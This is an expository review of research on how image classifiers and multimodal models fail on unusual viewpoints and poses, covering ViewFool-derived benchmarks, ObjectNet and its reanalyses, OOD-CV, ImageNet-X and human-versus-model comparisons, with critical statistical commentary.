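Running a search for every new model takes a lot of computation, and testing models on a fixed set of images takes less. Dong and colleagues built such a benchmark, ImageNet-V, by drawing 100 viewpoints for each of their 100 objects from the distributions that ViewFool had found against ResNet-50. All 10,000 images have a white background. Most of the 40 classifiers they tested scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views of the objects, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.9%, from a very large version of MAE. Larger networks generally did better than smaller ones of the same design. Training methods that protect against small perturbations or image corruption did not help much.

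ImageNet-V+ is ten times as large as ImageNet-V, with nearly 100,000 images of 1,000 objects in 100 classes. GMVFool found its viewpoints by searching against ViT-B/16 instead of ResNet-50. The best of 40 classifiers, again the largest MAE, scored 29.4%. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some well-known models. The ImageNet-V column is derived from failure rates that Dong and colleagues report for views from the same distributions.

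| Model | ImageNet-V | ImageNet-V+ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 11.2 | 15.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 18.0 | 11.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 20.9 | 13.9 |
| DeiT-B | 30.7 | 17.5 |
| Swin-B | 40.4 | 24.0 |

Ruan and colleagues also tested vision-language encoders such as CLIP, which can classify an image by finding the class name that matches it best. They report each loss relative to ordinary ImageNet photographs. A fairer baseline is IM3D, the collection of ordinary renderings that shows the same 1,000 objects, because then only the choice of views changes:

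| Model | IM3D (%) | ImageNet-V+ (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 53.4 | 2.5 | −50.9 |
| ALBEF | 52.9 | 26.2 | −26.7 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 66.6 | 38.0 | −28.6 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 76.2 | 48.5 | −27.7 |
| BLIP, ViT-B/16 | 70.7 | 40.1 | −30.7 |
| BLIP-2, ViT-G/14 | 83.8 | 57.9 | −25.8 |

Ruan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to viewpoint, but the evidence on this baseline is mixed. Apart from the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, all these models lose between 26 and 31 points of accuracy, whatever their size. The largest model does lose a smaller share of its correct answers, 31% compared with 50% for ALBEF. All of these encoders date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

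### Is a benchmark built from one model's failures fair?

One objection to both benchmarks is that each collects the failures of a single model, which may put that model and others like it at a disadvantage. The objection holds for the target model itself. When each network was tested on views found by searching against it, ViT-B/16 classified 29.1% correctly and ResNet-50 9.0%. On ImageNet-V+, whose views were chosen against ViT-B/16, ResNet-50 does better, with 15.7% to ViT-B/16's 11.8%. ResNet-50 was the target for ImageNet-V, and it is the only model in the first of the two benchmark tables above that scores higher on ImageNet-V+ than on ImageNet-V.

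There is much less evidence that the views are unfair to models similar to the one they were found against. Dong and colleagues tested nine other networks on two sets of views of the same 100 objects, one found against ResNet-50 and the other against ViT-B/16. The transformers DeiT-B and Swin-B failed about equally often on the two sets. Six convolutional networks, which like ResNet-50 are built from small image filters, failed 2 to 8 points more often on the views found against ResNet-50. But so did MLP-Mixer, which is neither convolutional nor a transformer, so those views may simply be harder. On ImageNet-V+, the version of CLIP with the same design as the model the views were found against scores 38.0%, far above the version built on ResNet-50.

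Most of the bad views are therefore bad for many models, so scores on ImageNet-V and ImageNet-V+ are reasonable for comparing models other than those the search targeted. The scores don't measure each model's true worst case, because a model that does well on another model's bad views may have bad views of its own that only a new search would find.

### Errors close to a correct view

ViewFool can search all the allowed viewpoints. In *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting*, Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2021) instead measured how far the camera has to move from a view the model gets right before the model makes a mistake. They also ruled out the usual explanation for such mistakes, that the training set had too few unusual views. They trained their networks on about half a million renderings of objects in 11 categories, with camera and light positions spread evenly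 over all directions. Every object had the same plain material and the same background.

CMA-Search starts from the camera settings of a correctly classified image. It draws a set of slightly different settings from a bell curve around the original, renders an image from each, and has the model classify the images. If the model misclassifies any image, the search stops. Otherwise it keeps the settings that gave the correct class the lowest scores, moves and reshapes the bell curve to fit them, and tries again for up to 15 rounds. All settings stay within the range that the training images covered.

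In over 71% of cases, the search found an error after changing the camera parameters by less than 3.6%. A search over lighting found errors in 33% of cases, with changes of less than 11.6%. The journal version, *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search* (2025), also reports 71% for the camera but 42% for lighting. For ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the average changes were 1.8% of the camera's range and 6.5% of the light's.

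Networks designed to ignore small shifts of the picture did somewhat better, but Madan and colleagues still found camera errors in 45% and 53% of cases. Transformers did worst, at 85% or 86%, although they had done best in Dong and colleagues' tests. Transformers may have done worst here because they tend to need more varied training data than renderings of a few hundred objects provide.

Madan and colleagues plotted the camera settings of misclassified images and saw no clear pattern, whereas ViewFool found broad clusters. The training data may explain this difference too. Networks trained on web photographs may fail across whole regions of viewpoints that they rarely saw in training, while Madan and colleagues' networks had seen every direction equally often. But pooling errors from many objects in one plot could also hide clusters that lie in a different place for each object.

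### How bad and how frequent

None of these searches measures how often a model would fail in use. Let $e(v)$ equal 1 if the model is wrong from viewpoint $v$ and 0 if it is right, and let $q(v)$ describe how often a camera in actual use takes each viewpoint. Then

$$\text{frequency of failure}=\mathbb{E}_{q(v)}[e(v)],\qquad \text{worst case}=\max_{v}\,e(v)$$

The worst-case error is 1 whether the model fails from half of all viewpoints or from one in a million. ViewFool's failure rate of 88.8% is an average over $p(v)$, a distribution the search chose because failures are common there, so it does not estimate how often ResNet-50 fails in use. The 71% reported by Madan and colleagues means that a search can find an error near most correctly classified images, not that their networks misclassify 71% of images.

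Random views measure how often a model fails when the camera is equally likely to be anywhere within the limits. People mostly take photographs from canonical views, so the model would fail less often on their photographs. A drone or a robot arm would have a different distribution of viewpoints $q(v)$. The direct way to estimate the failure rate in a given application is to record where its cameras go and test the model from those viewpoints. The worst case matters more if a camera may stay in one place for a long time, if a single error could have serious consequences, or if someone could deliberately choose a viewpoint that makes the model fail.

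### Training on the worst views

The obvious use for a model's bad views is to train on them. Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), which Ruan and colleagues developed together with GMVFool, alternates between finding bad views and correcting the classifier:

$$\min_{W}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{p(v_i)}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{p(v_i)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_W(\mathcal{R}(v_i)),\,y_i)\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(p(v_i))\Big\}$$

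The inner maximization runs the search described above for each of $N$ objects. The outer minimization adjusts the classifier's parameters $W$ to lower the loss on the views found by the search. Those views are then no longer the worst ones, so the search has to continue.

A full search for every object in every round would take too long, so after the first round VIAT updates the distributions of only a few randomly chosen objects per class. About half the time, it also uses one object's views for another object of the same class, since a classifier tends to fail on different sofas from similar directions. Each batch mixes renderings from these views with ordinary ImageNet photographs so that the network can still classify such photographs after training.

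Ruan and colleagues trained on 900 objects and set aside 100 for validation. This training raised accuracy on views found by GMVFool from 9.0% to 59.6% for ResNet-50 and from 29.1% to 83.1% for ViT-B/16. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs changed by less than half a percentage point. Training on random views instead of searched ones gave 33.5% and 67.3%, which is about half of the gain for ResNet-50 and about 70% of it for ViT-B/16. The mixture of bell curves added little to the training, since VIAT with ViewFool's single curve reached 58.8% and 82.0%.

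On ImageNet-V+, VIAT raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 11.8% to 75.5%. That figure calls for more caution because the benchmark shows the same 1,000 objects used to make the training set.

The gains were much smaller on images from other sources. ResNet-50 improved from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet, the set of household photographs, and from 64.7% to 66.0% on CO3D, a multi-view collection of real objects. On videos of five kinds of everyday object, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 5.5 points. The photographs may contain few of the views that VIAT helps with, or the network may have learned to handle odd views mainly in renderings. These results cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and they leave open whether training on viewpoint helps with other factors.

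### What a ViewRS certificate guarantees

Higher accuracy after VIAT could also mean that the bad views have become harder to find. Ruan and colleagues therefore added ViewRS, a method that works from the other side and tries to prove that no failure exists within some distance of a given viewpoint. It replaces the classifier with a smoothed one, which averages the classifier's outputs over many renderings from slightly different viewpoints. Because an average changes slowly as the camera moves, one can calculate how far the camera may go before the answer could change:

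$$\|\xi\|_2\le\frac{\tilde\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is the change in viewpoint and $\tilde\sigma$ is the amount of random variation in the renderings. $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the smoothed scores of the top class and the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\tilde\sigma = 0.1$ and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.128.

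A radius of 0.1 allows a turn of up to 3, 7 or 18 degrees, depending on the axis. The limit applies to the total change, so a camera that turns about several axes at once can turn less about each. VIAT raised the average radius around each object's usual view from 0.105 to 0.150 for ResNet-50 and from 0.167 to 0.201 for ViT-B/16. The share of objects with a correct certified answer rose from 41% to 77% for ResNet-50 and from 78% to 94% for ViT-B/16.

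These certificates cover small movements around an ordinary view, not the quarter turns on which models do worst. The proof uses 1,000 random renderings per object and allows a 0.1% chance of error. It applies to the smoothed classifier and the NeRF's renderings of the object. An ordinary classifier given a single photograph has no such guarantee, because smoothing requires renderings of the same object from many nearby viewpoints.

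## What do photographs taken under controlled conditions show?

Photographs avoid the main weakness of renderings, their artificial look, but give the experimenter less control. A program can turn a rendered kettle by exactly 2 degrees without changing anything else. Someone who tips a real kettle on its side has to hold it or prop it up, and the lighting and nearby objects will differ between kitchens.

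Researchers have dealt with this in several ways. ObjectNet had people take new photographs according to instructions, OOD-CV collected photographs in which mainly one factor is unusual, and ImageNet-X labelled existing ImageNet photographs.

### How people took the ObjectNet photographs

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to photograph objects in their homes. Each worker chose an object from a short list, and a phone app then randomly assigned a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), a camera viewpoint (from the top, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations.

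Workers saw a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turn from the object's usual position into the required one. They were not shown a picture of the object because it might have steered them towards one kind of chair or teapot. They then lined up the real object with the same box drawn over the camera image, and most managed this to within about 20 degrees.

Workers sent in 95,824 images, and Barbu and colleagues removed nearly half. Many of the 5,982 workers had photographed a screen instead of a real object, and others worked from shared premises, where the same backgrounds would have recurred. The final dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes.

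ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids adjusting a model's parameters on the images. Each image has a thin red border so that anyone building a training set can recognise and exclude test images. Testers have to crop it off first. The border is one pixel wide according to the description, but two according to the notes on a repackaged copy, Hugging Face's *ObjectNet*. If the notes are right, cropping only one pixel from each side leaves a red line around every picture.

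The random settings are the main strength of the design. In photographs from the web, kettles mostly stand upright in kitchens, so a network can learn to rely on the kitchen to recognize them. The ObjectNet app was as likely to assign a kettle to a bedroom as to a kitchen.

### The original drop, and what cropping recovers

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks released between 2012 and 2018, all trained on ImageNet. On the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet photographs than on ImageNet photographs. Newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap stayed about the same.

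Ali Borji objected that this comparison mixes up two tasks. Most ImageNet photographs show one object close up, while many ObjectNet photographs show a room with several things in it. A network that labels a photograph of a banana on a table "table" gets no credit. In *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), Borji drew a box around the named object in each of the 18,574 images of the shared classes and gave the networks only what was inside it.

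Accuracy on the crops was 10 to 15 points higher than the figures Barbu and colleagues had published for full images. When Borji ran his own code on both the full images and the crops, the gain was 20 to 30 points. This gain was larger because his scores on full images were lower than the published ones. Barbu and colleagues possibly scored higher because they had combined each network's answers over several altered copies of an image. For bananas, average accuracy rose from 27% to 70%.

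Subtracting 10 to 15 points from the original drop leaves 25 to 35. Borji estimates a smaller remaining drop of at least 15 points, but he assumes that cropping would add as much as 30 points to the published scores, and nobody has measured that gain. He also did not crop the ImageNet photographs, and if cropping helps there too, the remaining gap is larger than he estimates.

Barbu and colleagues, however, describe the objects in their images as mostly centred, rarely hidden and often free of clutter. They also found a drop of similar size in top-5 accuracy. This counts against the idea that networks mainly name the wrong object in the room, though in a crowded room all five guesses could name other objects.

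Cropping may have helped partly because the networks had been trained on less cluttered pictures. Borji tested this on another dataset, COCO, by training one copy of a small network on full images, one on crops and one on cut-out objects, then testing each on the kind of image it was trained on. Accuracy was 66.9% for full images, 78.0% for crops and 80.3% for cut-out objects. Cropping therefore helped even when the training and test images were of the same kind, although the test had only 300 images in ten classes.

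Cropping removes the other objects and most of the room, but it also makes the object larger in the picture. So we cannot credit the recovered points to the removal of clutter alone. The object's larger size may also contribute, as may the loss of a misleading background, which is one of the factors ObjectNet was designed to vary.

One could instead keep the whole scene and use an object detector, a program that draws a box around each object it finds and names it. Borji tried this for 29 classes in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). The score, out of 100, combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. The better of two detectors scored 51.2 on COCO's own images and 23.9 on ObjectNet's. The size of this drop is hard to interpret because Borji had marked only one object per image, and a detector that correctly found a second one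 would probably lose marks for it.

Perfect accuracy on ObjectNet is also out of reach. In an earlier version of the reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Borji lists images with wrong labels, objects in near darkness, a fan blurred by motion, and pet food identifiable only by reading the container. Barbu and colleagues report that seven people scored around 95%, but they call this result preliminary. The participants also had to say which objects were in the scene, which is a different task from choosing one label.

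### Has the gap closed?

The best published accuracy on the 113 shared classes appears to be 88.2%, from *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced a family of pretrained encoders from Meta. Like CLIP, these encoders need no training on the test's classes. The table gives percentage accuracy for three sizes of Perception Encoder and of SigLIP 2, a similar family.

| Encoder | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ObjectNet (113 classes) | ObjectNet (all 313) |
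|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, B | 78.2 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
| Perception Encoder, B | 78.4 | 71.9 | 58.3 |
| SigLIP 2, L | 83.1 | 84.4 | 73.2 |
| Perception Encoder, L | 83.5 | 84.7 | 74.3 |
| SigLIP 2, g-opt | 85.0 | 88.0 | 78.1 |
| Perception Encoder, G | 85.4 | 88.2 | 79.0 |

The largest encoders score higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but ObjectNet's score covers only 113 kinds of household object, while ImageNet's covers 1,000 classes, including many easily confused dog breeds. The higher score therefore doesn't show that unusual views are easier for these models than ordinary ones. A fair comparison would need accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same 113 classes, which Barbu and colleagues used in 2019.

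Even without that figure, the gap for the best encoder is at most 11.8 points, because accuracy on the ImageNet photographs cannot exceed 100%. The original gap was 40 to 45 points. The best encoder's true gap is probably smaller than 11.8 points, because ImageNet has wrong and ambiguous labels too.

On all 313 classes, the best encoder reaches 79.0%. *Perception Encoder* argues that this is a better test than the usual subset, which favours models that recognise ImageNet's classes well. The full set also leaves more room for improvement. But the score could be lower than on the subset because there are more names to choose from, so it isn't evidence that viewpoint still causes a fifth of the answers to be wrong.

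Model size affects accuracy much more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. From the smallest Perception Encoder to the largest, accuracy rises by 16.3 points on the 113 classes and by 7.0 on ImageNet. The smaller encoders also take in smaller images, so the extra detail in the larger images may account for some of the difference. Further training on 22 million videos added 1.1 points on ObjectNet and 0.2 on ImageNet. The videos may have helped by showing objects from angles that photographers avoid, but they could also have helped with clutter or blur.

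Encoders that learn without captions have improved as well. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a gain of 13 points over DINOv2 on ObjectNet, which puts the new model just behind Perception Encoder and ahead of SigLIP 2. The test kept all the encoders fixed and trained only a simple classifier on their features to recognize ImageNet's classes. The gain is much larger than the differences Leinberger found between versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 on most rendered views. Better handling of clutter or unfamiliar rooms could explain this, because it would raise an ObjectNet score without helping much on Leinberger's images, but the two tests also used different classifiers.

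The images have been public for years, and the newest encoders learn from billions of web pictures. The red border keeps test images out of the training data only if the people who collect those pictures check for it. Some of the improvement could come from training on test images, but performance rises steadily with model size in two separate families, which suggests that most of the improvement is real.

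### Which factor caused the drop?

ObjectNet photographs combine unusual rotations, viewpoints and backgrounds, so the total drop in accuracy reflects their combined effect. Barbu and colleagues tried to separate these effects by comparing the best and worst settings of each factor for ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50. They found gaps of about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint, and concluded that these three factors explain much of the drop.

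The method behind this conclusion produces gaps in accuracy even where there is no effect. Barbu and colleagues ranked the settings from best to worst within each class, then averaged the ranked results over classes. They wrote that accuracy would be roughly even if the room made no difference. But each class has only about 164 photographs, or 41 per room, so some room will always score highest by chance.

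The size of this effect is easy to estimate. ResNet-152 was right on 29% of the images. If its true accuracy were 29% in every room, the expected difference between the best and the worst of four rooms would be about 2.06 standard errors:

$$2.06\sqrt{\frac{0.29\times 0.71}{41}}\approx 0.146$$

That is nearly 15 points, the same as the reported gap for background. Accuracy varies a lot between classes, which lowers the estimate to perhaps 13 points. For three viewpoints with 55 photographs each, chance alone would produce about 10 of the reported 15 points. The gap for rotation is the least reliable, because some rotations have few photographs or none in a given class. Background and viewpoint may still matter a great deal, but these figures are not enough to show it.

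Barbu and colleagues also made one exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet, retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of its photographs. With 8 images per class, accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39%, and with 64 it reached only 50%. On other datasets, 8 images per class typically add about 37 points. They take this as a sign that the difficulty comes from the factors they varied rather than from some peculiarity of the photographs that a network could quickly learn. The small gain does suggest that the network's features are poorly suited to these images, but clutter and small objects could also cause that.

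A better analysis is possible in principle because the app chose the settings at random. An analyst could compare all the kitchen photographs with all the bedroom photographs, and differences in rotation and viewpoint would roughly average out. The analyst could also look for combinations of settings that reduce accuracy more than their separate effects would predict. This would require grouping similar rotations, because each of the 600 combinations of room, viewpoint and rotation has only about 31 photographs across the shared classes.

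Separating the factors requires the settings of each image, and it's unclear whether these are publicly available. Barbu and colleagues wrote in their 2019 paper that the dataset comes with additional annotations for each image, but they did not list them there. The description of the copy on Hugging Face mentions the three controls and the matching ImageNet labels, but not a record of each image's rotation, viewpoint or room.

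Even with the records, some causes would be hard to separate. A bottle tilted at 45 degrees needs a hand or a prop to hold it, and Borji found many images in which a hand hides part of the object. The measured effect of rotation in ObjectNet would therefore include the effect of hands. Rotation and viewpoint also overlap, because an upright kettle seen from above shows much the same surfaces as a kettle tipped towards a camera at its side. Lighting, distance and clutter were left to the workers.

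### One unusual factor at a time

*OOD-CV* (2021) is designed to avoid the mixture. The name refers to out-of-distribution images, which are unlike those in the training set. The benchmark has real photographs of ten object classes, and each group of test images is unusual in mainly one respect: the object's shape, texture, pose or surroundings, or the weather. Shape and texture here are properties of the particular object, such as a chair's odd design or a car's unusual paint job.

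The dataset includes a training set, and a pose counts as unusual if the training photographs do not show it. Researchers can train a network on the ordinary photographs and measure its accuracy gap for each factor separately. The images are labelled for classification, object detection and 3D pose estimation, so researchers can do this for all three tasks. An extended version, *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), adds partly hidden objects.

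In the experiments, some factors reduced performance much more than others, and their ranking depended on the task. Convolutional networks and transformers did about equally well. Some results suggest that networks with a built-in 3D representation of the object handle unusual shapes and poses better, plausibly because they can compare the image with the object as seen from other sides.

When photographs are chosen because one factor stands out, other factors can vary too. Cars seldom lie on their roofs except after accidents, so a photograph of an overturned car will often also show dents, broken glass and a ditch. An upside-down bicycle is probably under repair and may lack a wheel. Snow covers part of a car, hides its colour and changes how the road behind it looks.

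For *CNS-Bench* (2025), researchers trained a ResNet-50 on the training photographs of OOD-CV, then tested it on that benchmark's weather photographs and on generated images of the same kinds of weather at increasing strength. Accuracy stayed higher on the generated images, and the researchers infer that the real photographs contain strong factors besides the weather.

This inference is plausible but not certain. The generated snow may have been milder than real snow, in which case the explanation would not involve a second factor. Alternatively, the image generator may have favoured typical views of each object, which are easier to recognise. The real photographs would then be harder partly because of viewpoint, so the explanation would still involve a second factor.

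### Labels on existing photographs

In 2022, Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues released ImageNet-X, which adds labels to existing ImageNet photographs. They asked people to compare each image with typical photographs of the same class and mark what was different about it. The 16 possible answers include pose, background, colour, size, lighting and whether something blocks the object. The labels cover all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and another 12,000 from its training set.

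With these labels, one can divide a model's error rate on images with an unusual pose, for example, by its overall error rate. A ratio of 1 means the model makes errors on such images at its overall rate. The team calculated these ratios for 2,200 models and found that the models tended to fail on the same factors, whatever their design or training method. They made the most errors on images with an unusual texture, an unusual subtype of the class or a partly hidden object.

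These ratios describe which photographs models get wrong, and they can mislead about the reason. Suppose that pose has no effect on a model at all, but that the model misclassifies 40% of dark images and 10% of bright ones. Suppose also that half of the images with an unusual pose are dark, and only a tenth of the others. The model's error rate is then 25% on unusual poses and 13% on the rest:

$$0.5\times 40\%+0.5\times 10\%=25\%\qquad\qquad 0.1\times 40\%+0.9\times 10\%=13\%$$

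Pose appears to lower the score by 12 points although it has no effect, because darkness is a confounder. Comparing dark images only with dark images and bright ones only with bright ones would remove the false effect. But this requires lighting labels and enough images of every combination of pose and lighting, and photographers take few pictures of upside-down objects in the dark.

Classes can also be confounders. Dogs appear in many poses, and ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds that are hard to tell apart, so a model's errors on dogs in unusual poses may be due more to the similarity of the breeds than to the poses. ImageNet-X also reflects the views that people like to photograph, so an "unusual" pose in it may be a sleeping dog, which is far less extreme than many of the rotations in ObjectNet.

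### What each design can answer

| Dataset | What its makers control | What may still vary together | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Room, camera viewpoint and rotation, drawn at random | All three, plus clutter, light and hands | How much accuracy does a model lose when household objects appear in unplanned positions and places? |
| OOD-CV | Which factor is mainly unusual in each group of photographs | Whatever naturally accompanies that factor, such as damage to an overturned car | Which kinds of unusual photograph are hardest for a model trained on ordinary ones? |
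| ImageNet-X | Nothing in the photographs, only the labels | Any factors that occur together on the web, and the class itself | What do the photographs that a model gets wrong have in common? |

None of the three was designed to photograph an object under ordinary conditions and then again in the same place with only one thing changed. ObjectNet's baseline, for example, is ImageNet, which contains photographs of different kettles. The rendered tests compare the same jeep before and after a single change, so only that change can explain a difference between the two images. A photographer could do the same with a tripod, a fixed lamp and a turntable, but could cover far fewer objects and rooms. Until someone does this on a large scale, renderings are better for finding the cause of failures, and photographs are best for checking whether failures found in renderings also occur in real scenes.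 Models rank similarly on Leinberger's renderings and on ObjectNet, which suggests that they do.

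## Do people and multimodal models recognise objects in unusual poses?

A model's failure to recognise a rotated object means less if people fail too, but Abbas and Deny did not test people on their images. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave the same images to people, vision networks and multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images.

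### The images and the task

Ollikka and colleagues took one 3D model for each of 51 ImageNet classes, such as canoe, cannon and corkscrew, and rendered it without a background. They turned each object to 180 random orientations and ran the images through Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 (EfficientNet below), the network that had lost the least accuracy in Abbas and Deny's tests. For each object they kept one rotated image that EfficientNet named correctly and one that it got wrong. EfficientNet made no errors on six objects, so the final set has 51 upright images, 51 rotated images it got right and 45 it got wrong, or 147 in total.

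Each question offered the correct name and a wrong one. The wrong name was EfficientNet's answer when it had misidentified the object, and usually its second choice when it had been right.

Twenty-four people took part. Half saw each image for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150 milliseconds. A flickering chequerboard then covered the same spot for half a second to interrupt further processing, and the two names appeared afterwards. Each person answered 49 questions and saw each object in only one pose. They also answered questions about the same images with no time limit, taking two seconds on average.

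Each model had to choose between two names for the object in each image, so guessing would give 50%. The five vision networks were among the best in Abbas and Deny's study, and the name with the higher score counted as the network's answer. Six multimodal models received the image and both names in a prompt. For SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP, the answer was the name it matched more closely to the image.

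| Observer | Upright (%) | Rotated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100 | 79.7 |
| SWAG (best vision network) | 100 | 70.1 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
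| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

With unlimited time, rotating the objects had no measurable effect on people's accuracy. They made about four errors in 384 answers on rotated objects, and some participants reported pressing the wrong key or misunderstanding a name. The vision networks' accuracy fell by more than 30 points on average. The artificial look of the images cannot explain this drop, because the same networks scored between 91% and 100% on objects rotated by no more than 10 degrees.

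Both Gemini models came within a few points of people, while every other multimodal model lost at least 14 points. Claude 3 Opus scored below 50%, but with only 96 images the shortfall could be due to chance, and any reply other than the two names counted as an error. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have done well because it trained on more images, more rotated objects, or even these same 3D models, which were available online. Google has published too little about the training data to confirm or rule out these explanations.

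### What people gain from more time

A short exposure reduced people's accuracy much more when the object was rotated. Going from unlimited time to 40 milliseconds lowered their accuracy by 8 points on upright objects and 29 on rotated ones. At 150 milliseconds, their accuracy was the same as with unlimited time for upright objects but still 10 points lower for rotated ones.

Ollikka and colleagues consider three explanations for the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds. The brain may need longer to gather enough evidence from a difficult image. Signals may also need to travel back and forth within the visual system. This seems to begin about 80 milliseconds after an image appears, and the chequerboard would interrupt it. Or the visual system may need to exchange signals with other brain regions, for example to move the eyes from one part of the object to another, though this probably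 starts too late to explain the improvement. The vision networks process every image in a fixed number of steps, so they have no counterpart to any of these processes.

The comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds is cleaner because the two groups did the same task and only the exposure time differed. The unlimited condition also changed two other things. People saw the names alongside the image, so they could check each name against it, and they had already seen every image once. Ollikka and colleagues expect the earlier glimpse to have made little difference, since the task is so easy without a time limit. Having the names in view could matter more and may account for some of the last 10 points.

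### Did the choice of images favour people?

Nearly half of the rotated images are in the set because a network failed on them. If networks tend to fail on the same images, this selection would lower the other networks' scores but not people's.

Ollikka and colleagues acknowledge the problem and respond by separately examining the 51 rotated images that EfficientNet got right. People scored nearly 100% on these, compared with an average of 80.0% for the five vision networks and 82% for SWAG, the best of them. This is a good reply, because choosing images that one network got right should, if anything, help other networks.

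But the selection does exaggerate the average loss. On the images that EfficientNet got wrong, the five networks scored only 54.2%. Such images make up 47% of the rotated set, whereas Ollikka and colleagues put EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%. If the chosen images are typical of their groups, weighting the two scores by that rate gives an estimate for random poses:

$$0.855\times 80.0\%+0.145\times 54.2\%\approx 76\%$$

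This is 9 points higher than the reported average, but still about 23 points below the human score.

The reply also doesn't address the problem with the wrong names, which EfficientNet supplied for both groups of images. For the canoe they were "hair slide" and "toaster", and for the bow tie "Band Aid" and "hammerhead shark". Someone who could see only that the object was long and hollow would still reject "toaster". The networks, by contrast, had to choose between the correct name and one that a similar network was prone to give. A fairer test would also include wrong names that people find tempting, such as "kayak" for a canoe. People would probably make more errors on that test, but confusing a canoe with a toaster would still be a failure for a network.

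### What a choice between two names hides

Because each question offers two names, an observer who knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 70%. By this calculation, SWAG recognised only about 40% of the rotated objects, as did people given 40 milliseconds. GPT-4o's score falls from 84.8% to about 70%, while people with unlimited time remain near 98%. The two-name format makes the gap between people and most models look smaller than it is. The correction is approximate because a network that tends to choose the wrong name will do worse than guessing.

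The names also serve as hints. A person who sees only a frame with thin legs may recognise a stretcher as soon as the word appears. Ollikka and colleagues call this retrospective thinking, and point out that multimodal models can do it too because they receive the names in the prompt. A vision network, by contrast, scores all 1,000 classes without receiving the two names offered in the question.

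With open naming, observers would have to produce the word themselves. They could no longer gain points by guessing between two names, so scores would probably fall for both people and models. Open naming is harder to mark, since someone has to decide whether "boat" is good enough for a canoe, but it is closer to what a robot or a photo search has to do. The score of 98.9% shows that people can tell which of two names fits a turned object, so it is only an upper estimate of how often they could name the object unaided.

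On the images that EfficientNet got wrong, rephrasing the question lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%. Changing the order of the two names had no effect.

### Do people in a hurry make the same errors as networks?

People who saw rotated objects for 40 milliseconds were almost equal in accuracy to the vision networks, at 69.8% and 67.1% respectively. People might therefore process a brief glimpse much like a vision network, which passes the image through its layers once. If so, people and networks should fail on the same images.

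Two observers with similar accuracy will agree on many images by chance, so a count of agreements is not enough. In 2020, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between two raters, applied to whether each answer is right or wrong. Suppose that observers $i$ and $j$ answer the same $n$ questions, and that on $e_{ij}$ of them they are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are $p_i$ and $p_j$, the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are

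$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{e_{ij}}{n},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

and error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For example, suppose two observers are each right on 70 of 100 images. Their expected agreement by chance is $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$. If both are right on 60 images and both wrong on 20, they agree on 80, and $\kappa=(0.80-0.58)/0.42\approx0.52$. The value of $\kappa$ would be 1 if they failed on exactly the same 30 images, about 0 if their errors were unrelated, and −0.43 if they never failed on the same image.

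Ollikka and colleagues found that the five networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with the errors of people who saw each image for 40 milliseconds. They conclude that people with so little viewing time recognise objects differently from these networks.

This conclusion may well be right, but kappa is weaker evidence for it than it seems. If people at 40 milliseconds were guessing on more than half of the rotated images, many of their errors were random and would match anyone else's only by chance. Each person also saw only a third of the images, so Ollikka and colleagues had to combine three people's answers into one artificial observer. The choice of images also raises the networks' agreement with one another. Even if their errors were unrelated within each group of rotated images, mixing an easy group with a hard one would give a kappa of about 0.08.

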